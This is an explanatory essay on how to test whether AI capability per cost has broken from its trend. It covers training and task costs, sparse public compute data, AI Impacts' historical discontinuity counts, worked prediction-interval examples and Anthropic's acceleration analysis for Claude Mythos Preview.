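# Detecting real discontinuities in AI capability per cost when data are sparse and undisclosed

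## What it means to break a capability-per-cost trend

Capability per cost is how well an AI system performs relative to the resources behind it, which may be the computation used to train it, the money spent on training, or the money a user pays to have it do a task. Researchers who track AI progress fit trend lines to these quantities, and developers occasionally announce results that appear to lie well above the line. Checking such a result would be routine statistics if the developer also published what the system cost to train and run. Leading developers seldom do, so outsiders have to combine the statistics with guesses about the missing costs.

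### Capability, time and cost

Capability scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, such as exam questions with known answers or faults in real software that a model must repair. Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's early model GPT and its much stronger successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On most benchmarks, the best models reach nearly full marks within a few years, sometimes within months. Analysts of long trends therefore prefer broader measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human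 working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

The frontier is the best result any system has achieved by a given date. Epoch AI fits its ECI trend only to models that held the top score on the day of their release. An analyst can also draw a frontier for a fixed amount of compute or money, such as the best score available for 10^25 training operations or for one dollar a task. A small model can lead at its own price even if its score is far below the overall record.

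Most trend lines plot capability against time, because release dates are public. But training runs have grown larger in the same years that algorithms have improved, so a trend over time combines both effects. Plotting capability against cost is one way to separate them. The cost axis is logarithmic, so the step from 10^24 to 10^25 operations is as wide as the step from 10^25 to 10^26. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises in roughly a straight line on this axis, which means each tenfold increase in training compute yields about the same gain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, so they need a logarithmic scale too.

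### Which cost

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The count should include both pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it learns from rewards for good answers. Leaving out reinforcement learning can create a false break in the trend. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example, using data released by Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, yet it scored 137 against o3's 149 on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. A plot of capability against pretraining alone would put o3 well above the trend line, even though much of its gain came from reinforcement learning.

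Training cost is what the developer paid for the training operations, so it depends on hardware prices as well as on the method. If a developer trains a model with the usual number of operations on chips that do the same work for a third of the price, capability per training dollar jumps even though capability per operation stays on its old trend.

Price per task is the cost of using the finished model. A model can move a trend in this price without setting a capability record. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes performance close to that of the company's larger model, Opus 4.8, at lower prices. On the ECI, Sonnet 5 scored 155.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 157.7, while the frontier was at 162.5. Sonnet 5 is unremarkable when capability is plotted against time, about seven points below Epoch AI's trend line, but it may be a real advance when capability is plotted against price.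 According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), competition is shifting toward cost now that the leading models are close in ability, so advances of this kind matter more than they did.

Price is also a commercial decision, so a model's capability per cost can change when the model does not. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and $10 per million output tokens, and said it would charge $3 and $15 from September, a 50% increase. Price per token also doesn't determine price per task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

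### The working formula

A simple equation keeps the ordinary sources of progress apart:

capability = a + b × log10(cost) + g × time + scatter

The term a is the score of a model that costs one unit on the analyst's starting date. The term b is the gain in score from multiplying the cost by ten at a fixed date. The term g is the yearly gain at a fixed cost, which comes from better algorithms, data and training methods. Scatter is the remaining variation, including benchmark noise and the particular strengths of one model. "Cost" can be any of the three costs above, but it has to be the same one throughout.

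Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 0.39 for each tenfold increase (0.168 × 2.303). They put g, the yearly gain from algorithms, at about 0.30. On their scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a tenfold increase in compute adds a little over a third of the difference between them. Because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the training compute needed to reach a given score falls each year to roughly a sixth of the previous year's amount. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year. Algorithms account for 0.30 of that, and the other 0.25 is what one would expect if compute per training run grew about 4.5-fold a year.

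These numbers are uncertain. The estimate of b rests on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and the results differed so much between families that the yearly saving in compute could be anything from none to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues estimated b within families because Meta had trained each family with a single recipe. Across the field as a whole, compute and algorithms have improved together, so it is hard to tell a large b and a small g from a small b and a large g. The formula also assumes that b is the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test.

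A real efficiency break is a change in g, or a shift in the level a, that extra cost does not explain. If a developer trains a model with a hundred times the compute of its predecessor and b is 0.39, the score should rise by 0.77 immediately, which is more than a normal year of frontier progress. Plotted against time, the model would look like a breakthrough even though capability per unit of training compute had not changed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raises this possibility about one strong result on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. That single data point might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that nobody can sustain.

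### Jumps, slope changes and outliers

A jump is a one-off rise in the level of a trend, after which the old rate may resume. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. An outlier is a single point off the trend that later points do not confirm. Jumps and slope changes count as breaks, or discontinuities, when they are too large to be explained by ordinary scatter around the old trend. The table uses invented scores, without scatter, for models that were each trained with 10^25 operations.

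| Month of release | Old trend continues | Jump | Slope change | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 12 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 18 | 115 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| 24 | 120 | 128 | 136 | 120 |
| 30 | 125 | 133 | 149 | 125 |

The last three columns are identical at month 18. An observer who has seen no later model can tell that this one is eight points above the line, but not which of the three columns is correct. In this example the next release is enough to tell them apart, but only because the invented scores have no noise.

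The best-documented slope change in the ECI followed a similar pattern. It came after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Yet o1-mini, the earliest reasoning model on that frontier, scored 136.6, within the range of about 127 to 138 that the non-reasoning trend predicted for the next model. OpenAI's o1 came three months later and scored 142.7, clearly above that range. These figures track capability over time. Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, so a faster frontier does not by itself mean more capability per dollar spent on a task.

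When a trend appears to break also depends on whose frontier is charted. In a late-2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone, and that the slope of Anthropic's frontier roughly doubled only in late 2025. A single chart for the whole industry would date the change to 2024 and hide Anthropic's similar change a year later.

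The size of a jump also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units as a thermometer does. An eight-point gain at 115 may be a quite different amount of improvement from an eight-point gain at 160, so a bend in the trend line may come from the scale rather than from a change in the rate of improvement.

### How thin the public record is

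Fitting the formula requires systems whose cost and capability are both known. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) counted such systems by looking for an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon for each of 62 selected systems, in a record that ends on 12 August 2026. Of the 62, 27 are closed, meaning that users reach them only through a company's service, and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

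| Systems in Costa's record | Compute only | Time horizon only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | 19 | 7 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 that Costa selected. No open-weight system has a time horizon. That leaves seven systems with both figures, all closed and none from 2026, the year of the most disputed results. Fitting three coefficients to seven points leaves four degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, and adding one term for a jump and another for a slope change leaves only two. The gaps also follow developers' disclosure habits, so analysts can't treat them as random.

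Costa calls the record an audit sample, not a census. It covers systems that were important or needed for the planned analysis, and it omits four known systems that Costa lists. The share of closed models without a compute figure could therefore be higher or lower across all releases than in this sample.

Radar Digital reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), observed that "most" means the strongest models could have used more. The disclosure also gives only an upper limit, which is consistent with both 10^25 operations and nearly 10^26. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, that difference is equivalent to about sixteen months of algorithmic progress.

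Forecasters need to know whether a trend has broken because their projections depend on how much of past progress came from compute. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, ask what happens to time horizons if compute grows more slowly. Developers need to know if they have promised to hold back or add safeguards once their models reach a set level, since a break means they will reach it sooner than planned. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal of this kind from OpenAI's chief scientist, for laboratories to adopt common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Governments need to know because some have written compute thresholds into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set theirs at 10^26 operations, and Anthropic has asked for 10^25, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*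 (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in a little over two years, or sooner if there is a break in g. Even outsiders with privileged access cannot always check whether a trend has broken. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

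## Past discontinuities and how their size is measured

Most technologies have longer records than AI does, so researchers can see how often their trends broke. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, searched the history of ships, bridges, explosives, computer chess and other fields for sudden advances. The group wanted a baseline for how likely AI is to jump ahead of its trend. It last made substantial changes to the results in April 2020. The investigation gives the size of every break in years of progress at previous rates, so readers can compare an advance in bridges with one in computer chess.

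### Years of progress at previous rates

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. A researcher chooses a metric, such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and collects each record value and its date. For each new record, the researcher decides what trend the earlier records followed, extends that trend to the new date, and divides the amount by which the record exceeds it by the old yearly rate.

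Suppose the last record was 600 units, five years ago, and the metric had been rising by two units a year. The trend predicts 610 units today, so a new record of 800 is 190 units above trend, or 95 years ahead at two units a year. AI Impacts gets the same result by converting the 200-unit gain into 100 years of progress and subtracting the five years that have passed. A researcher who instead judged the growth to be exponential, at a third of one percent a year (also two units a year at 600 units), would put the same record about 81 years ahead.

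The researchers choose the trend by judgment, within a few rules. They assume a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly follow another shape, and they lean towards exponential in doubtful cases. They take the average rate between the first and last records of the chosen period, without fitting a line to the points in between. A single surprising record does not change the rate they expect, but after two in a row they start a new, faster trend at the third point. They don't test a record if it has fewer than two earlier ones or if they suspect earlier data are missing. Because they subtract the years that have passed, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once shows no discontinuity.

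The team also leaves out a metric's first step from zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the first scooter of a particular brand, which took the number of such scooters from zero to one. Because the earlier rate of progress was zero, the jump counts as infinitely many years of progress. The same problem arises with the first model to score above zero on a new benchmark.

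The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends heavily on how fast the old trend was moving. In 1987 a new ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, raised the record temperature for superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance. AI Impacts puts the jump at 140 years of progress, which is about 57 kelvin at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. In the faster period that followed, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same jump would be ten years of progress.

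AI Impacts reports a break only if it is worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and calls it large at a hundred. These thresholds are far too high for current AI trends. At the pace of Epoch AI's index since reasoning models arrived, a ten-year break would be a score 140 points above the trend line. OpenAI's o1 was only about a year and a half ahead of the middle of the range that the older trend predicted. An analyst of AI can still measure breaks in years of progress, but has to look for breaks of months or a few years.

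### What the investigation found

The team gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made a sudden jump in progress. The suggestions came from questions it posted on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. It has not examined, or has only partly examined, around fifty of them. The published results cover 38 trends in 21 areas.

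| Size of break | Breaks found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Ten years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| A hundred years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

The team called a break from a well-formed trend "robust." For each case, a researcher judged whether the new value lay well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier data. If those data were sparse or fitted no consistent curve, even a large gap between the new value and the best-guess line was unsurprising, so the researcher did not count the break as robust. Statisticians would make the same check with a prediction interval, which uses the scatter of the old data to estimate a range for the next point.

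Only 20 of the 88 breaks passed. Two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, show why the check matters. Each looks like a jump of more than a thousand years of progress in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. But AI Impacts warns that these jumps could easily come from ignorance of earlier machines, since a missing record makes the next known advance look bigger than it was. Frontier AI has the same problem because developers do not release or describe everything they build.

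One event can break several trends at once, so the 88 breaks came from 63 events. Ten events produced a robust break of more than a century:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the steamship Great Eastern, 1858
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range artillery piece, 1918
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, 1931
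- nuclear weapons, 1945
- the intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957
- the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987

Five more events produced robust breaks of ten to a hundred years, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa. The other 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to mean much.

Jumps often coincided with changes in the rate of progress. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the yearly gain in airspeed records then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. The team found 15 trends with sharp changes in rate, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity. The team made this observation quickly and did not test it further. If the pattern holds, an analyst who sees a real jump should also expect faster progress afterwards.

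### Machine chess

The team tested two AI metrics, image recognition and chess, and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. The chess record is long and regular enough for a smaller jump to stand out. Chess programs have Elo ratings, in which a player 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that the best program's rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, at about 50 points a year, and then jumped.

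AI Impacts has published two estimates of the size of this leap. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress* dates it to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI* dates it to 2008 and calls it a four-year discontinuity. The two estimates agree if the first includes the year between one annual rating and the next, because five years of progress in one year is a four-year discontinuity.

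Part of the leap came from better computers. In 2008 the SSDF doubled the processor speed of its test machines, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system. The average program on its list gained 120 points. At the same time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists showed big jumps around then without any change in hardware, so Grace concluded that the hardware and the program each produced a large jump.

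If the jump is counted as five years of progress at 50 points a year, or 250 points, and hardware accounts for 120 of them, the program contributed 130. That is 2.6 years of progress at the old rate, which makes a discontinuity of 1.6 years. But the old rate also included gains from faster computers. If, for illustration, software had supplied only half of it, the 130 points would be 5.2 years of software progress and the discontinuity would be 4.2 years, slightly larger than before the hardware correction. The same applies to AI capability per cost. After removing the effect of extra compute from a jump, the analyst has to divide what is left by g, the yearly gain at fixed cost, because dividing by the faster overall trend makes the break look too small.

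The lead did not last. After the leap, SSDF ratings fell about as often as they rose until Grace's data end in 2012. If nobody improves on a program that is four years ahead of a steady trend, the trend catches up with it in four years.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the three-time European champion Fan Hui in all five of their formal games. In May 2017 a later version beat the world's top-ranked player, 49 years after the first attempt to write a Go program, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Before AlphaGo, Go programs had improved less regularly than chess programs. Grace put the improvement at about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year, but in one contest the handicap that programs needed to beat strong young players fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year and did not change over another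 three-year period.

Much of AlphaGo's advantage came from hardware. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) compares the versions DeepMind tested. The smallest ran on 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program on record. Between these versions, AlphaGo's rating rose from around 2200 Elo to well over 3000, from amateur to professional strength, with no change in the algorithm. Going from one GPU to 280 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 100 points. Grace had found about the same gain per doubling in earlier Go programs.

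AlphaGo was therefore a small advance at the scale of its predecessors but a large one in absolute strength. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argues that AlphaGo contained little new technique, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Brundage answers that an observer should adjust for hardware, data and effort before calling the result a break. AlphaGo learned from a large set of recorded games, and 15 to 20 people built it, while individuals, pairs or university groups had written most of its rivals. The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky's claim is about playing strength regardless of cost.

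Testing AlphaGo at the scale of its predecessors doesn't measure its ability to use more hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches for separating software progress from hardware progress. The first measures how little computation the new program needs to beat the old program running on its original hardware. The second measures how much computation the old program needs to keep up with the new program running on its own larger hardware. The results can be very different because programmers write each program for the machines of its day. The comparison between the smallest AlphaGo and Crazy Stone resembles the first match. Brundage suggested the second, with Crazy Stone or Zen running on a cluster the size of AlphaGo's. If the older programs had gained little from such a cluster, AlphaGo's ability to use it would count as software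 progress.

It is also uncertain how far ahead of schedule AlphaGo arrived. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, and he was off by one year. Progress then slowed, and a forecaster who updated the trend in 2014 would probably have predicted a later date. Brundage estimates that the victory was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule" on reported performance, but that it may not have departed at all from a trend adjusted for resources. AI Impacts once listed hardware-adjusted Go as a particularly important case to check, but its published investigation includes no study of Go.

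### How the choice of metric and trend changes the answer

The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola, and AI Impacts puts the ship 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, used length instead of weight and counted the years until a longer ship was built, which came to 41.

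Sempere also applied the years-of-progress measure to the fastest trip around the world, once using the travel time itself and once using its logarithm, which treats every halving as equal progress.

| Record | Discontinuity, travel time | Discontinuity, logarithm of travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 1586, followers of the first two explorers | 203 years | 240 years |
| 1870, liners and trains | 740 years | 1,986 years |
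| 1931, aircraft | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961, Yuri Gagarin's orbit | 1 year | 27.5 years |

On a linear scale, the first human spaceflight was almost exactly on trend, but only because the straight line was heading toward negative travel times. A logarithmic scale fits better and puts Gagarin's orbit well above the ten-year threshold. The choice of scale also matters for image recognition. Sarah Constantin's *performance trends in ai* (2017) at first described progress as slowing, because accuracy levelled off as it approached 100%. According to a later correction, progress on the logarithm of the error rate was roughly linear from 2010 to 2016, with a break in 2012 when deep learning arrived. AI Impacts measured that break on three versions of the error rate and found it smaller than ten years on all of them, though the earlier trend covered only two years of competition results.

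The measured size of a discontinuity also depends on which past data the analyst uses for the trend. Land speed records show no discontinuity of ten years or more against a single straight line through all of them. When AI Impacts divided the same records into several periods and gave each its own line, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

The choice of metric has the largest effect on the measured size of a discontinuity, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. They were about 7,000 years ahead of earlier explosives in energy released per unit of weight, but not clearly an improvement at all in energy per unit of money. AI Impacts calls the evidence on cost weak, however. Similarly, Eli Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead in cotton cleaned per person per day, but AI Impacts doubts that it was a large discontinuity in cost.

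Across the collection, breaks were more common in metrics that captured only one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in metrics close to the product's purpose. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 breaks each, and 11 of them had at least one break of a century or more. The six trends that approximated a product's overall performance averaged 0.3 breaks each, and none had a break that large. A broad capability index divided by cost is more like the second kind, which is a reason to expect fewer breaks in it, though six trends is a small sample.

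### What base rate the count supports

AI Impacts calculates that 1.4% of new data points were robust breaks of a century or more. If that figure is a plain share of all data points, the counts in the earlier table imply about 2% for robust breaks of ten years or more and about 9% for all breaks of ten years or more. The difference between these two figures depends entirely on the researchers' judgment of which trends were clear. A rate per record fits AI better than a rate per year, because frontier models set several records a year. The team's yearly rates are 0.1% for large robust breaks, averaged across trends, and about 0.02% for discontinuities over all the years of all the metrics. Long stretches of ancient history with hardly any data lower the second rate.

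AI Impacts treats all of these figures as a loose upper bound because it looked for technologies that people remembered as sudden and did not sample trends at random. Sempere raises the same problem with the Great Eastern, which he noticed because it was surprising, and suggests working through lists of engineering fields instead. The figures could also be too low in places, since the team followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed breaks outside that period. The team's count rose as it worked, from around five verified breaks of more than ten years in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress* to a final 20 robust ones. The team adds that the data probably contain many minor errors.

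Among trends with at least one large robust break, the rate per data point rises to 4.9%. Selecting trends that have a break raises the rate automatically, even if breaks are spread at random, so AI's 2024 break is not by itself a reason to use the higher figure for AI. A better check is how often a trend with one such break had a second, and only two of the twelve did.

The count also excludes breaks worth less than ten years of progress. The 88 breaks therefore omit the 2008 chess leap, which was worth only four years, and would omit o1's lead of about a year and a half. Since the disputed AI results are also below the ten-year threshold, the investigation does not estimate how often breaks of their size occur.

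## Testing one new result against a trend

When earlier results follow a line, an analyst can use a calculated prediction interval instead of AI Impacts' case-by-case judgment. Analysts usually choose a 95% interval. If the trend still holds, the next result should fall outside it only one time in twenty.

### Deriving the interval

Suppose n earlier results follow a straight line plus random scatter with variance σ². The analyst fits the line by least squares, choosing the slope and level that make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. A line fitted this way always passes through the average date and the average score, so the forecast for a new date t is

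forecast = mean score + slope × (t − mean t)

The new result can differ from this forecast because it has scatter of its own, with variance σ². The mean score is also uncertain, because it comes from n scattered results, and its variance is σ²/n. The slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the earlier dates from their mean. A slope error matters more the further t lies from the middle of the data, so it adds σ²(t − mean t)²/Sxx. These three errors are uncorrelated if the scatter is independent from one result to the next, and their variances then add up:

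standard error = s × sqrt(1 + 1/n + (t − mean t)² / Sxx)

Here s is the residual standard deviation, which estimates σ. To calculate it, the analyst adds up the squared misses, divides by n − 2 and takes the square root. The divisor, called the degrees of freedom, is n − 2 because fitting a slope and a level uses up two of the n results.

The 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus the standard error times the critical t value. That value would be 1.96 if the analyst knew σ exactly, but it is 2.78 with four degrees of freedom and 12.7 with one. Three earlier results leave only one degree of freedom, so almost no new result can count as a break. More data shrink the second and third terms under the square root but not the 1, because the next result will scatter around the trend however well the analyst knows it.

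The formula also works with the logarithm of cost in place of the date on the horizontal axis. For a trend in both time and cost, a matrix expression replaces the last two terms, but the logic is the same. Both versions require a cost for every result, including the new one.

### Six records and a surprise

In this invented example, six record scores are spaced half a year apart, and a least-squares line through them rises 3.8 points per half-year.

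| Step | Score | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 104 | 103.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 107 | 107.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 112 | 111.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 115 | 115.2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 119 | 119.0 | 0.0 |

The squared residuals sum to 0.80. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives s = 0.45. The mean step is 3.5 and Sxx is 17.5, so for step 7 the three terms under the square root are 1, 0.17 and 0.70. The standard error is 0.45 × 1.37 = 0.61. The forecast is 122.8, with a 95% interval from about 121.1 to 124.5.

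A seventh model scores 127, which is 4.2 points, or 6.9 standard errors, above the forecast. If the old trend still held and every assumption were correct, a result this far above the line would occur about once in 900 tries. At the earlier rate of progress, the excess equals 4.2/3.8 = 1.1 steps, or a little over half a year. An analyst can therefore be very confident that a break is real even when it is worth only a few months of progress.

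A walk-forward check complements the formula. For each past release, the analyst fits the line to the results available then and records how far the next result missed the forecast. Here the forecasts for steps 4, 5 and 6 miss by +1.3, −0.5 and 0.0 points. None is close to 4.2, so the seventh result would have stood out in this series without any assumption about the shape of the scatter.

### What weakens the verdict

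The figure of 6.9 standard errors leaves out the error in the scores themselves. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 on the ECI, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, which implies a standard error of roughly two points. If the seventh model's score had an extra error of that size, the standard error of the comparison would rise from 0.61 to 2.09, and the excess would be 2.0 standard errors, which is borderline significant.

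If every score had an independent two-point error, the six old records would also scatter by about two points, and s would already include that error. But much of the error in an index is common to all models, because they take many of the same benchmarks, and an error that moves every score equally does not distort the trend. Error specific to the new model can mislead the test, and it is especially likely when the model sets a record, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a model.

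Published error bars can also be too narrow. Anthropic computes them for the AECI by refitting the scores 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, this gives a spread only about half as large as the error from drawing a fresh set of benchmarks, because any two of the 80% samples share most of their benchmarks.

Mixing sources adds a bias that error bars don't include. Donahue (2026) found in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that developers reported benchmark scores 1.13 percentage points higher on average than outside testers measured. An index built from developers' own scores differed from one built from outside tests by 6 to 11 points. Adding a developer's figure to a trend of independent measurements could produce the whole 4.2-point excess.

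Correlated errors make the interval too narrow. Suppose each of the six models has two near-identical versions with the same score, and the analyst lists both. With twelve results, the formula gives an interval of 121.7 to 123.9, about a third narrower than before, although the analyst has learned nothing new. The same problem is harder to see when a company releases several models built on one base, or when one strong benchmark result lifts a whole model family.

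The width of the forecast interval also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the analyst adds a squared term so that the line can bend, the bend fitted to these six records is exactly zero and the forecast stays at 122.8. But the interval doubles in width, to 119.4–126.2, because the data can't rule out a slight bend, and its effect would grow quickly beyond the last record. The new result of 127 is still outside the interval, but now by less than a point.

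With real data, a forecast can depend heavily on which curve is fitted. Before METR had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue forecast its time horizon from its score on a capability index. Six curves fitted to the same 19 models gave forecasts from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, with four of them between 10 and 17. Both extreme forecasts came from curves that fitted those models better than a straight line did. The curve with the worst fit, a power law, made the smallest typical error when Donahue left out one model at a time and predicted it from the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also compares candidate curves by how well they predict data they were not fitted to. On that test, three of four capability metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration.

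Plotting models by release date can also mislead, because analysts seldom know when a model finished training. In the illustration, the trend rises 0.63 points a month. Suppose the company held back each of its first six models for half a year and released the seventh at once. By training date, the seventh comes two steps after the last record instead of one. The trend then predicts 126.6, so a result of 127 is unremarkable. A longer delay than usual before release can instead hide a real break.

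A 95% interval produces false alarms even when all its assumptions hold. An analyst who checks forty releases a year against such intervals should expect one to land above the range by chance. The rate is higher if the analyst also searches for the break date that gives the most striking result.

### Why one point cannot identify the kind of break

Even if we are sure the trend broke, we still don't know how it broke. We can compare three models of the six records and the new score of 127, each of which adds one term to the old line. The jump model adds a constant to every result from the new one onwards. The outlier model adds a constant to the new result alone. The slope-change model adds an amount that grows in proportion to the time since the break.

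All three terms are zero for the first six results, which came before the break, and each can take any value for the seventh. Least squares therefore sets each term to 4.2 for the seventh result, the gap between that result and the old line. In all three models, the line through the first six results doesn't change, the seventh residual is zero, and the squared residuals add up to 0.80. The models also have the same number of fitted terms, so criteria that penalise complexity can't separate them either. Any reason to prefer one model has to come from outside the seven results.

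The size of a slope change is as uncertain as its existence. The new rate is 8.0 points a step if the change happened at the sixth record, but 12.2 if it happened halfway between the sixth and seventh.

The models disagree only about the next result.

| Model | Forecast for step 8 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 126.6 | 124.7 to 128.5 |
| Jump | 130.8 | 129.0 to 132.6 |
| Slope change at step 6 | 135.0 | 132.1 to 137.9 |

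One more result would probably settle the question here, even though the last two intervals overlap slightly, because the excess is large compared with the scatter. If the seventh model had scored 124.6, just outside the original interval, the three forecasts would be only 1.8 points apart. Their intervals would then overlap heavily, and the analyst would need several more results.

The test needs to include models that fall short of the record, because leaving them out can hide an outlier. If the seventh result was an outlier, the eighth should score about 126.6, which is below the record of 127. A chart of records alone would omit the eighth result, which is the one that exposes the outlier.

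### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners because the model can find and exploit software flaws. In its system card, the published report on the model's tests, Anthropic used the AECI to check whether its progress had sped up. It kept each model's best-scoring configuration, discarded models that did not set a new company record, and fitted one line before a chosen break date and another after it. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this for three break dates, the releases of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the method, gives the slopes in points a year.

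| Break set at | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier rate hardly depends on the break date, but the later rate more than doubles when the break moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line runs through only two models, released two months apart, so any unusually large rise between them becomes a very steep annual rate.

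The invented series behaves the same way. Its ratio is 2.1 with a break at the sixth record, 1.6 at the fifth, and 1.3 at the fourth, though all three ratios come from the same surprising seventh result. A ratio of 4.28 is therefore not evidence of a bigger break than a ratio of 1.86. Searching over many break dates also affects the ratio, which is a separate problem.

The new result's distance from the old trend line is a steadier measure. A commenter on the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. The eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above their line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. With eight earlier models, an excess of 5.8 points falls outside a 95% interval if s is below about 1.9 points. Anthropic considered the old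 trend steady enough for a real departure to show.

Anthropic was more cautious about the new score. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the error bars large, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score. When it varied the data and the method, the upward bend remained but the size of the bend changed a lot.

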